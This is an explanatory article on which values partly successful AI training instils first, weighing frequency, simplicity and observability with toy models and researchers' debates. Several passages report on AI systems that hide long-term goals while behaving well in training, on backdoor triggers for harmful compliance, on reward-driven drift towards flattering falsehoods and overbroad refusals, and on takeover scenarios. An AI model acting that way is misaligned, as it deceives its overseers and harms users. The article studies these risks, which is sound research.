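# Which values generalise first when AI training only partly succeeds

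## What partial success means and why the order matters

Developers train AI systems such as chatbots to hold many values, such as telling the truth, helping the person who asks, refusing to help with weapons and accepting correction. Training partly succeeds when the system learns only some of these values, or follows a value in some situations but not others. A value generalises when it carries over to situations unlike those in training, and researchers would like to predict, before a training run, which values will generalise first. The main candidate predictors are frequency (how often training examples bear on a value), simplicity (how little information it takes to state the value, given the concepts the system already has) and observability (how reliably the person or program grading the system can detect whether it followed the value).

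The UK government's AI Security Institute works on a broader version of the problem. Its *Learning Theory* agenda concerns how training shapes generalisation, and starts from the fact that a model can do well on its training measure and still act unsafely in a different setting.

### Values and the stages of training

A value is a standard that guides a system's choices, and it shows most clearly when it conflicts with another standard. A chatbot that answers geography questions correctly reveals little about its honesty, because the honest reply is also the helpful one. Honesty and helpfulness can conflict when a user asks for praise of a weak business plan. An observer who sees many such conflicts can work out which standard governs the system's choices and how much of one standard it gives up for another.

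A language model can usually explain values that it does not follow, because its training text includes a great deal of moral philosophy. It might write a competent essay against factory farming and then, when a user wants the cheapest way to house laying hens, recommend cages without mentioning the birds' welfare. Brian Tomasik makes the same point about far more capable systems on his website Reducing Suffering. He thinks such a system would surely come to understand what people intended, but he is unsure whether it would care. Asking a model to state its values therefore mostly tests its knowledge.

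Most current systems are language models, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and picks up facts, styles and moral concepts, including some its developers don't want. Some developers add midtraining, which is further training on selected documents, such as descriptions of how they want the system to behave. Post-training then shapes behaviour more directly. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns from examples of the responses developers want. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of responses, one of which someone has marked as better. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, a person or program scores them, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score. Developers save copies of the model during training,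 called checkpoints, which let researchers see when a behaviour appeared.

A model can acquire a value at more than one of these stages. The *Model Persona Research Agenda* comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity that tries to reduce the risk of extreme suffering from advanced AI. According to the agenda, a model already has traits after pretraining, in bundles that mirror which traits go together in human writing, and post-training mostly recombines and reinforces these bundles. Training one trait could then bring along others that nobody trained. The agenda adds that this account probably fits training on instructions better than it fits reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

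### Three senses of "first"

Asking which values come first can mean any of three things. The *earliest* value is the one the model follows soonest in training. The *easiest to teach* is the one that needs the fewest relevant examples. The *most durable* is the one that lasts longest as situations grow stranger or as later training pushes the model towards other things.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a set of examples in random order. Every example bears on courtesy, one in twenty bears on refusing dangerous requests, and one in five hundred bears on concern for animals. The developer counts a value as learned once the model upholds it in nine out of ten test conflicts. Later, the developer trains the model further on terse programming work and runs the tests again.

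| Value | Examples seen before the model learned it | Relevant examples among them | Conflicts in which it still holds after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | 2,000 | 2,000 | 40% |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 10,000 | 500 | 85% |
| Concern for animals | 50,000 | 100 | 60% |

Courtesy appears first, because it is in every example, but it also takes the most examples to train. Concern for animals appears last and takes the fewest, perhaps because the model already learned the concept in pretraining and only needs examples of when to apply it. Refusal is in the middle on both measures but is the most durable. Each column gives a different order, so someone who looked only at the checkpoints would wrongly conclude that courtesy lasts longest.

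A value might withstand months of further training and still fail in an unfamiliar situation, so there is more than one kind of durability. Whether durability or ease of learning matters more depends on the use. A group that can contribute only a few hundred training examples needs to know which values a model can learn from so few, while anyone worried about a powerful system outside human control needs to know which values are durable.

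### Forms of partial success

A value may simply be missing. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) that holds every human value except a preference for novelty. It would steer towards a future in which the same best day repeats for ever. They do not expect this outcome, since anyone skilled enough to give an AI every other human value could probably fix the omission in time. The online essay *Risks from Approximate Value Learning* gives a milder example, in which an AI with no grasp of the pleasure of eating might serve people dull food but otherwise do little damage.

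In other cases the value is present but confined to familiar situations. A system may behave humanely in training and testing, where it has few options and people are watching, but differently once it has far more power to reshape its surroundings. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares think that current good behaviour is weak evidence of how a system would behave with that power. Long tests can also miss rare failures. The same online essay describes a robot that folds towels well but has a one in 100 million chance each second of deciding to take over the world. It would have about a 73% chance of getting through a year of tests, and its expected time to failure is a little over three years.

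A system can also learn a cue instead of the intended value. A cue is a visible feature that goes along with the value in training. Smiles go along with happiness, so a system that people reward for making them happy might learn to produce smiles. Yudkowsky's illustration is an AI that tiles the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The system's record can look perfect whichever one it learned, and an observer can find out which only in a situation where the cue and the value would lead to different actions.

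### Who asks, and why

Much of the interest comes from people planning for failure. In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden supposes that developers have failed to align powerful AI systems and that those systems have ended up in positions of power. He asks which properties people would still want the systems to have, and how anyone could have influenced those properties with methods that fell short of making the systems safe. His candidates include a cooperative disposition, an absence of spite (a preference for frustrating what others want), and some desire for humans to do well by their own standards.

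The argument depends on some values being harder to instil than others. Corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct or shut down the system, may be an unnatural property that training rarely produces, but an absence of spite need not be as hard to get. Finnveden thinks nobody would get anything as complex as the whole of human values without highly targeted search or design, but he finds it plausible that some training schemes often produce some of the simpler properties.

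He also gives a reason to prefer values that come easily. The properties he cares about have to hold in strange future situations where humans no longer have full control, which trainers cannot rehearse. If trainers fine-tune hard for a particular behaviour, they may get a shallow fix that covers only the cases they can test. A property that appears without much targeted pressure seems to him somewhat more likely to generalise further. The invented case above shows that this conjecture need not hold, and it should be tested by experiment.

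In *Plan B*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Julian Stastny (2025) of the Center on Long-Term Risk addressed the objection that developers who can influence a misaligned system a little should be able to align it fully. He offered several intuitions in reply. A system that behaves well in training only to serve a hidden long-term goal would score equally well with many different hidden goals, so training leaves their content partly open, and a small push might settle it. Such a system would also have trouble keeping its hidden reasoning wholly separate from the processes that produce its good behaviour, and training can change whatever the two share. Some goals are compatible with others. For example, a system that wants paperclips could make red ones to please someone who likes red things. Lying about goals also takes effort and is risky, so a system might misrepresent only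 some of its goals and leave the rest exposed to correction.

Stastny called these considerations "super theoretical", but he also had some results. His team gave models a hidden trigger that made them comply with harmful requests. Later training without the trigger could make the triggered answers less useful to a wrongdoer, while ordinary refusal training changed them little. This is weaker evidence for partial influence than it might seem. A colleague proposed a control in which the model learned to prefer even a refusal in German to harmful help, and Stastny expected the control to work well too, because training on any output a model would rarely produce can have very wide effects.

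The Center's earlier plan, set out in Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, was to identify and measure properties that make AI systems more likely to take part in catastrophic conflict. It has since widened the question, and its staff now concentrate on how malicious traits such as sadism and spite arise and how to steer them. They reject a simple division into aligned and misaligned systems, and would rather have a misaligned system that is indifferent to humans than one that is actively malicious. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, they concede that the project could fail if certain traits help with almost any goal, because enough optimisation may then produce those traits whatever anyone did earlier, and early influence would not last.

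For animal advocates, the question matters even if developers succeed, because a system could do everything its users want and still give animals no weight. Post-training on users' approval may even remove concern for animals, since people who ask for dinner ideas tend not to welcome remarks about animal welfare. If training can instil a general respect for the preferences of all beings, that would serve animals far better than a narrow aim of pleasing the user. Some advocates doubt that current training will shape a superintelligence's values at all, so for them too the issue is whether trained values last.

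### The dispute over partial values

All this effort assumes that some good values are better than none. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that for a superintelligence. They argue that good behaviour has more than one dimension, and that a system that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because it could behave that way for many reasons that would not lead to a good future. A system might hold all human values at a low weight and act on them once its other values are satisfied, or it might hold only some fragments of human values. They think partly successful training would more likely produce fragments, and that people would flourish under a superintelligence only if the outcome it most prefers, among those it can reach, includes flourishing people.

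A partly learned value could lead to bad outcomes even if it sounds right. If a system acquired a slight preference for "free people getting what they want", it might grant any wish without safeguards until someone wished for humanity's destruction, fix the morality of the 2020s in place permanently, or count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences would also distort this one, much as humans who want to preserve nature might still eliminate its worst parasites. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that developers would not need to list every human value if they could build a system that robustly did what people mean, but they regard this as far beyond current methods.

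In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell formalise the worry about missing values. They describe a person whose utility rises with each of several attributes of the world, though limited resources prevent the attributes from all rising together. A robot optimises a proxy objective that includes only some of these attributes. Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an included attribute and improve its score, so the state would not be final.

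The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective. Suppose, for illustration, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system optimises, it can pass through a state where all four are at 5 and the total is 20. It then continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two reach zero, which leaves a total of about 14.1, lower than at the start.

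That loss is modest because nothing could fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers cases where the loss can be larger. It requires, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under that condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility to or below any given level, provided that an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. They also prove that when the condition fails, this guarantee does not hold for at least one incomplete proxy.

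It is unclear how far this applies to trained systems. The robot in the model pursues a fixed objective to the limit, and a language model with patchy values may not. The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, recorded a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. Even in the model, the harm disappears if the robot holds constant every attribute the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person who keeps revising the proxy can obtain steady improvement, under further assumptions that include the robot wasting no resources and changing the world slowly enough. An incomplete set of values is therefore much less dangerous when the system accepts revision, which is a particular reason to want corrigibility early.

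The theorems also concern attributes that are missing from the objective, whereas the optimistic reply concerns values that have a very small weight in it. If diversity and well-being have one hundredth of the weight of the other two attributes in the recommender's objective, they end at about 0.07 each instead of zero. This result depends on the squares in the constraint, which make each further gain in revenue use up more of the limit. With a plain limit on the sum of the four attributes, diversity and well-being would still end at zero. Whether such a small weight is enough depends on how much the AI would have to give up to satisfy the value. Finnveden points out that the solar system is a negligible fraction of the resources within reach of an AI that cares about the whole universe, so such an AI could spare humanity and give up very little.

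Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued along these lines in the discussion below Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. He defines kindness narrowly, as respect for the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist. He argues that humans have a little of it and would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on it, although evolution did not select for it directly. Because AI systems learn from human writing and come under pressure to appear kind, he sees no basis for near certainty that they won't devote even a trillionth of their resources to it. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, partly because an AI might care a little about people and still kill them in a conflict.

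Soares answered that giving people what they want can easily ruin them if they gain power before wisdom, and that only a narrow range of ways to care about humans would leave them well off. Christiano thought this made help sound stranger than it is, because someone who tries to help creatures that plainly dislike the help will usually try something else. Oliver Habryka, who also took part, doubted that kindness towards existing beings would survive intense optimisation, and expected an AI with some regard for human-like things to prefer an idealised version to living humans. They disagreed about whether an AI's kindness would last, which one human example cannot settle.

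The two sides are closer on which values matter most. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares grants that an AI with broad, cosmopolitan care for others might be fine even if it did not share human tastes in art or humour. It would be much worse for an AI to lack concern for people than to lack those tastes, so predicting which values will take hold is much more useful than predicting how many will.

Some partial sets of values may be worse than none. Another participant in the same discussion asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness should not also have a trillionth part of enjoyment in its enemies' suffering. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with their own preferences; he had argued only against complete indifference. Tomasik had developed a related idea about a "near miss", his term for an attempt at alignment that falls just short of success.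 He argues that an AI that cares only about paperclips has little reason to create minds, whereas one that nearly shares human values might create a great many.

He gives two examples. In the first, which he hopes is unrealistic, an AI has a perfect description of human values with the sign reversed, so it pursues the worst outcome instead of the best. The better people have specified their values, the worse the result. In the second, people ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its notion of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of minds with depression or other severe disorders. By this reasoning, the risk of a near miss is close to zero with no alignment research, rises to a peak with partial alignment, and falls to zero with perfect alignment.

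Even a remote chance of a reversed sign could matter to someone trying to reduce suffering. On a rough calculation, if the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering it could, any probability of a reversed sign above one in a million outweighs everything they could hope to prevent. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic, and he is unsure that near misses are worse overall. An AI with slightly wrong values might still know to avoid the most extreme agony, while one that cared only about paperclips would simulate suffering creatures if that were useful. In his example of the disordered minds, the AI has learned to create minds in great numbers but has not quite learned what makes a mind's life go well, and it would do much less harm if only one of these were true.

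## The proposed criteria and the reasoning behind them

Frequency, simplicity and observability come from different literatures, and no single source appears to list all three. The case for frequency is based on the mathematics of small networks, where researchers can calculate exactly what the network has learned at each point in training. Simplicity is an old idea in learning theory, and alignment researchers disagree about what it implies for human values. Observability comes from the concern that graders sometimes reward the wrong thing.

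The criteria also relate to different senses of "first". Frequency mainly predicts which value a system follows earliest, simplicity predicts which value needs the fewest examples, and observability predicts whether further training strengthens or weakens a value.

### Frequency

In a simple model, a learner has one adjustable number, or weight, for each value. Every weight starts at zero, and the learner fully holds a value once its weight reaches a target. Each training example affects at most one weight. An example about honesty moves the honesty weight towards its target by a small, fixed fraction of the remaining distance. If a share f of the examples is about honesty, the remaining distance shrinks at a rate of f times that distance, so it decays exponentially. After training time t, the honesty weight has covered a share 1 − exp(−ft) of the distance from zero to its target.

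*Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula for a linear model, with f replaced by the average squared size of an input feature. If the feature is 1 when an example bears on the value and 0 otherwise, that average is the frequency.

Suppose 10% of the examples involve honesty and 0.1% involve concern for animals. When the learner has learned 90% of honesty, it has learned only 2.3% of concern for animals, and it needs a hundred times as much training to reach 90% of that too. By then it will have seen as many examples about animals as it needed about honesty, so in this model a rare value takes longer to learn only because its examples appear less often.

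Adding a second layer of weights changes the timing of learning. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed networks in which the input passes through two layers of weights with no other processing. Such a network cannot compute anything that a single layer could not, but its response to a pattern depends on the product of two weights, one from each layer. Each weight grows at a speed that depends on the size of the other. When both start near zero, the product barely changes at first. Then growth in each weight speeds up growth in the other, and the product climbs steeply before levelling off at its target.

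The time a network takes to learn a pattern is roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's strength, meaning how closely an input goes together with the right output across the training data. Because each learning curve is mostly flat early on, the network can finish learning one pattern before it visibly starts on the next, so it learns in steps.

The table applies the two formulas in Nam and colleagues' paper to three values that differ in frequency. It shows how much of each value a network has learned when it has learned 90% of the most frequent one. Each target is 1, and the two-layer network starts at 0.001.

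| Examples that bear on the value | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 68% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

A value that is half as frequent lags somewhat behind in a one-layer network, but a two-layer network has hardly begun to learn it. If training stopped at this point, the two-layer network would have learned one value almost completely and the other two hardly at all, although the training data covered all three.

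Saxe and colleagues also restate a result from earlier researchers about networks whose middle is too small to hold every pattern. If the middle has room for ten patterns, the network ends up with only the ten strongest, however long it trains.

A later paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018), applied the theory to how children learn categories. In its example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network separates animals from plants first, because that distinction accounts for more of the data than the one between birds and fish. When it has learned that a salmon is an animal but cannot yet tell fish from birds, its estimate that a salmon can fly rises, then falls as it learns the difference. A network that has partly learned a set of values might similarly apply a broad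 lesson too widely. It might refuse every question about poisons, including how to store bleach safely, until it learns to distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones.

In this theory, a pattern's strength depends on more than its frequency. Saxe and colleagues assume that inputs are equally common and unrelated, so a pattern is strong when many items share it or when it affects many properties. Under that assumption, a one-layer network learns all the patterns at about the same time, and the differences in speed come entirely from the second layer. Nam and colleagues allow frequencies to differ, and in their two-layer formula the learning speed depends on frequency multiplied by the size of the target. A network can therefore learn a rare value as quickly as a common one if the rare value makes a larger difference to the right answer.

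It is also unclear how much of this applies to ordinary networks, which apply nonlinear functions between layers. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves in one nonlinear network, but warned that the match probably depends on the problem. Nam and colleagues gave an example in which a formula fitted to the first skill roughly predicted when a small nonlinear network learned the others.

The training method matters too. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies a model that predicts each word from the one before it. The paper assumes that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. Under gradient descent, the basic training method, the model learns each word at a rate equal to the word's frequency. The number of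 steps needed to reach a low error then grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size, because the many rare words take so long to learn.

Developers usually train language models with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. Kunstner and Bach studied a simplified stand-in, sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step. In their model, a word's frequency affects the size of the correction to its weights but not the direction, so sign descent moves a rare word's weights as fast as a common word's. The number of training steps needed grows only with the square root of the vocabulary size, which makes training about a hundred times faster at common vocabulary sizes.

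This weakens the argument for frequency but doesn't eliminate it. Kunstner and Bach analysed training that uses all the data at every step. Developers train on small batches, and a batch with no examples about animals provides no new correction on animals. The benefit also depends on the data, because sign descent scales worse with vocabulary size than gradient descent does when frequencies fall off more steeply than Zipf's law.

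A more basic objection is that frequency cannot separate a value from a cue that always accompanies it. If every honest answer in training is also cautiously worded, the system gets as many examples of caution as of honesty. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) make the general point that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but generalise differently because they compute their answers in essentially different ways. Something besides frequency has to determine which network a developer gets.

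### Simplicity

The usual proposed criterion is simplicity, and its standard measure is description length. A rule's description length is the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, in its shortest statement in a given language. A learner with a simplicity bias gives each rule a starting weight that halves with every extra bit. If two rules fit the training data equally well, the shorter one has more weight, and the longer one can overtake it only if the learner sees examples that the shorter one gets wrong.

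Many researchers think that neural network training has a similar bias towards simplicity, although networks do not calculate description lengths. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of an online introduction to AI alignment, applies this idea to values. It argues that if a system has a component that learns to predict reward, that component will tend towards rules that predict reward well and are simple for a neural network to learn. Such rules may not seem simple to people, and something that seems simple to people, such as valuing love, may be complex for a network without the brain circuits that produce love in humans.

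A related finding is the "Frequency Principle", which *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) attributes to Xu and colleagues. It states that networks tend to fit the smooth, slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying parts. The name is misleading because the principle concerns a kind of simplicity, not how often examples occur.

Description length depends on the concepts that the language already contains. "Prefer whatever a good doctor would advise" is a short rule for anyone who knows what a doctor is, but it becomes very long if it must also explain medicine. The same value can therefore be much simpler for a pretrained language model than for a network trained from scratch.

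People commenting on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online forum essay, lost sight of this distinction. One participant argued that human values must be fairly simple, since shifting a model's internal activity along a single direction can switch the model between good and bad behaviour on many topics. Another replied that a model probably also has a single direction for elephants, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number, because the number works only if the rest of the network already contains the concept. The first participant accepted this and instead suggested an upper limit on the complexity of human values. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, contains some idea of goodness along with everything else it knows, so that idea must fit into 64 billion bits.

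For comparison, suppose a pretrained model has a million concepts, all equally easy to reach. Picking out one takes about 20 bits, because 20 yes-or-no choices distinguish about a million options. If goodness is one of those concepts, post-training has to supply only about 20 bits, and the billions of other bits can come from pretraining.

The essay measures the complexity of a set of values by the number of separate features it takes into account. Using Abbeel and Ng's formula for learning from expert demonstrations, the essay calculates that values with 1,000 features would require about 20 billion demonstrations, and values with 10 features about 200 times fewer. However, the formula only gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, so fewer might be enough. The essay's author also expresses little confidence in the exact figures.

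Researchers disagree about whether pretraining supplies a usable concept of human values. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth gives an influential argument that it might. He begins with a complete simulation of some people, molecule by molecule. The simulation contains all the information about their values, but nobody could find the values in it without a further description of where to look. Good prediction alone is therefore not enough to make values easy to locate.

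Yet networks trained for prediction often make concepts easy to point to. Researchers have found single units, or simple combinations of them, that respond to trees. Wentworth explains this by arguing that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of the information about a thing that matters far away from it. For an observer across a field, it matters that something is a tree, but not exactly where each of its cells is. A system with limited capacity needs such summaries to predict well, so people and AI systems should arrive at many of the same ones. This claim is called the natural abstraction hypothesis.

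Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He thought there was about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems ends up with a simple internal representation of human values. If that representation exists, he gave a 10–20% chance that a system trained on data about what people want would use it to do well in training. He put the chance of the whole path working at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. Even on this relatively optimistic account, most of the difficulty lies in getting a system to act on a concept it already has.

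One objection is that human values are not uniquely simple. If pretraining gives a system a short way to refer to what people value, it probably gives an equally short way to refer to what people will approve of. *What Values May an AI Learn?* argues this against several attractive targets. For example, "do what the human wants" has to mean something like what the human would want if they knew all the consequences, which seems more complex than whether the human will like a piece of text. Simplicity would then favour seeking approval over doing what people want, or at best favour neither.

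Another objection is that a system will get evidence that its beliefs are wrong, but not necessarily that its values differ from those its developers intended. If it has the wrong boiling point for a solvent, its distillations will fail, and it can trace the error whatever its goals are. But a system that values users' approval, when its developers meant it to value users' welfare, need not fail by its own standards. The natural abstraction hypothesis describes structure in the world, which a system has to capture to predict well but need not reflect in its goals.

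Some people reply that training corrects values as well. This seems right, but only where graders can recognise the mistake. If graders mark a system down for lying, a lie lowers its score as much as a false belief does, and the corrections become finer as the system improves. A system that has learned never to lie gets a low score when it spoils a surprise party, and so learns the exception. But graders see a limited sample of behaviour and misjudge some of it, whereas the laws of chemistry apply in every experiment.

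The objections also leave open how bad a slightly wrong value would be. *But exactly how complex and fragile*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares values to faces. A written description of a face may leave out the nostrils. A modern machine learning system's impression of faces is also imperfect, but it usually still looks like a face. Values learned from data may likewise contain many small errors but few large omissions. The comparison is encouraging about partial success, but only if the system was learning the value itself and not a cue.

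### Observability

Training on scores or comparisons rewards what graders detect. If a system violates a value and the grader does not notice, the response scores as well as one that respects the value, and sometimes better. The prediction is that a system will learn values whose violation is plain in the response itself, such as courtesy or refusing to give instructions for a bomb. It will less reliably learn values whose violation graders can recognise only with facts they lack, such as honesty about difficult questions or about whether it checked its work.

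*What Values May an AI Learn?* considers honesty in an imagined chatbot that learns from human feedback. One component of the chatbot predicts what the user will say, and another predicts reward. The second component could learn to predict less reward for any statement that differs from what the system believes, which would be a rough form of honesty. It could instead learn to predict less reward for any statement that differs from what the system thinks the user believes. The two rules are about equally simple, because the system already tracks the user's beliefs to predict their replies.

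The two rules agree on most questions but disagree when the system knows something the user does not. A comfortable falsehood earns a high reward if the user fails to notice it is false, and an unwelcome truth earns a low reward if the user mistakes it for an error. Only the second rule predicts these rewards, so each such case weakens the honest rule, and the second rule eventually replaces it.

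The essay describes a simplified design in which the reward-predicting component starts with no human-like tendencies. Current language models have no such separate component and start from human writing, which the essay suggests is a significant reason they are mostly nice. The argument is therefore strongest for systems whose behaviour comes mostly from reinforcement learning.

The main problem with using observability as a criterion is that training does not always reward the violations graders miss. Suppose a grader can check one answer in ten, always prefers the honest answer when they can check, and otherwise picks at random. The random picks favour neither honesty nor dishonesty, so the system learns only from the checked cases, which all favour honesty. It could learn to be honest only when someone can check, but that rule is longer than plain honesty and would earn no extra reward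 here. Poor observability therefore slows the learning of honesty in this case but does not reverse it. For training to teach the opposite value, graders would have to systematically prefer the violation, as people do when they reward flattery.

The criterion also applies less to supervised fine-tuning, where nobody has to detect violations, although a mistaken or careless writer may include one in the examples.

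### The three criteria combined

A simple calculation illustrates how the criteria interact. It assumes an idealised Bayesian learner, which starts with a probability for each rule and updates it according to how well the rule predicts the data. Real networks may behave quite differently.

The learner sees pairs of answers and which of the two a grader preferred. It considers two rules: a value, "prefer the more accurate answer", and a cue, "prefer the more confident answer". The value takes k more bits to state than the cue. The rules disagree on a share d of the pairs, and on those pairs the grader chooses the more accurate answer with probability q and the more confident one otherwise. Each rule allows for a 1% chance that the grader departs from it.

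With k = 20, the learner starts out giving the cue odds of about a million to one. Pairs on which the rules agree leave those odds unchanged. When the rules disagree and the grader picks the accurate answer, the value had given that choice a probability of 99% and the cue had given it 1%, so the odds move towards the value by a factor of 99. In bits, that is the base-2 logarithm of 99, or 6.63. When the grader picks the confident answer, the odds move back by the same factor. The average movement per disagreement is 6.63 × (2q − 1) bits, and the number of examples the value needs to catch up with the cue is about

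k ÷ [6.63 × d × (2q − 1)].

| Extra bits for the value (k) | Pairs on which the rules disagree (d) | Disagreements in which the grader follows the value (q) | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 100% | 300 |
| 20 | 1% | 75% | 600 |
| 20 | 1% | 55% | 3,000 |
| 40 | 1% | 100% | 600 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 100% | 3,000 |
| 20 | 1% | 50% | No number is enough |

Simplicity and frequency trade off smoothly. A value that takes twice as many extra bits to specify needs twice as many examples, or the same number with twice as many disagreements among them. The frequency that matters is how often two candidate values favour different answers. A million pairs in which the accurate answer is also the confident one all bear on accuracy but do nothing to separate it from confidence. A developer who wants to teach accuracy would do better to collect a few hundred pairs in which the confident answer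 is wrong.

Observability differs in having a threshold. Above q = 50%, worse grading only raises the number of examples needed. The grader who checks one answer in ten and otherwise guesses has a q of 55%, and needs ten times as many examples as a perfect grader. Below 50%, more data favours the cue. Suppose the value is the simpler rule and starts 20 bits ahead, but the grader follows it in only 40% of disagreements. The cue then overtakes it after about 1,500 examples, so an early test would show the value in place even though further training would remove it.

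The result is less reassuring if the learner can also consider a third rule, which is to predict the grader's choices. Suppose that q is 75% because the grader can check three quarters of the disputed answers and always prefers the confident answer on the rest. The rule "prefer the accurate answer when the grader can check it, and the confident one otherwise" then predicts every choice. If this rule takes 20 bits more to state than the value does, the value leads only from about 600 examples, when it overtakes the cue, to about 1,200, when the third rule overtakes the value.

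Wentworth describes such a window in general terms, in which the data is good enough to direct the system towards human values but too poor for the system to work out how people produced the data and aim at that instead. He warns that the window may not exist. In the example, it disappears if the third rule takes only 5 bits more than the value, because that rule then overtakes the value before the value has overtaken the cue. Random mistakes by the grader do not cause this problem, because they have no pattern for a rule to predict.

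The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If each rule allowed a 10% chance of departure instead of 1%, a single disagreement would move the odds by only 3.17 bits, and the first case in the table would need about 630 examples. A network might also blend the rules, or follow accuracy on some topics and confidence on others, instead of settling on one rule as the idealised learner does.

### Other candidates

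Several other proposals could be separate criteria or could work through the three above. The most prominent is fit with what pretraining taught. Joe Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that language models must understand concepts such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early in their development. He accepts that a system can know a concept without being motivated by it, but he thinks that having the concept so early makes it more likely to shape the system's motivations. He contrasts this with natural selection, which could not make humans care directly about genetic fitness because they had no concept of it until recently.

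Fit overlaps only partly with simplicity. A pretrained model probably represents cruelty and kindness equally well, so the two may be equally short to state. But the model may act on kindness more readily, since helpful advisers in human writing are more often kind than cruel. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version of this idea, in which traits come in bundles and post-training mostly reinforces some bundles over others. Fit and simplicity both change the Bayesian learner's starting odds, so an experiment has to vary one while holding the other fixed to separate their effects.

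Another candidate is support from related values. The 2018 paper by Saxe and colleagues describes a precise analogue, which they call category coherence. They imagine 1,000 items with 1,600 possible features, where the items in one category tend to share certain features against a noisy background. At one level of noise, the network can learn a category of 40 items that share 40 features, but not if the same items share only 20. The category is equally frequent in both cases, but in the second its items share too few features for the network to learn it. By analogy, a value might be learned more easily if it comes with related behaviours than if it stands alone.

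In the discussion of low-dimensional values, one participant expressed a similar hope, citing experiments in which training a model to write bad code also made it give false medical advice. If bad traits spread this way, good ones might too. Sceptics answer that having half of human values creates no pressure to acquire the other half, whereas being good at half of all intellectual tasks usually makes the rest useful to a system.

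A value may also fail because it conflicts with other rewards. A coding assistant scored on how quickly it passes tests loses time whenever it stops to warn the user that the tests are inadequate. Its score would fall even if the grader noticed the warning and agreed with it. Alignment researchers have proposed this idea mostly in online discussions. Such a conflict is a different cause from poor observability, but it would have the same effect on the Bayesian learner, because the score favours the value less often. Concern for animals could fade for this reason under training on users' approval, even if users can see that concern clearly.

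Another suggestion from these discussions is that a system's values come mainly from the part of training that produced its abilities. If so, an example would affect those values more in a long stage of reinforcement learning than in a short final round of fine-tuning, and counting examples across all of training would predict the values poorly.

The last proposed criterion is the variety of situations in which training presents a value. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to teaching a network to recognise forks. A developer who photographs a few forks from many angles and holds back some angles for testing learns little about how the network will handle a fork of an unfamiliar design. Similarly, a thousand examples of honesty in customer service might do less to make honesty generalise than a hundred spread across medicine, law and family quarrels. The value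 in the worked example had only one rival, but in practice a value has many, and each new kind of situation can rule some of them out.

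## The order in which small networks learn features

The formulas of Saxe and colleagues describe highly simplified networks. To find out what more ordinary networks learn first, researchers build datasets in which they control how complex each feature is and how often it predicts the right answer. A feature is a property of the input that helps predict the answer, such as the colour of an object in an image. After training a network, the researchers break the link between one feature and the answer and see whether accuracy drops. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2019 to 2024. None of them involves values, but much of the case for simplicity as a predictor comes from them.

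### Simple rules first

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, trained networks on yes-or-no tasks, such as telling animals from objects in small photographs. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the network after each small batch of examples. They compared each network with a linear classifier, which multiplies every pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. They measured how much information the network's answers gave about the correct label, and how much of that information the linear classifier's answers already gave. Measuring only how often the two agreed would have shown little, because any two classifiers that are mostly right will often agree.

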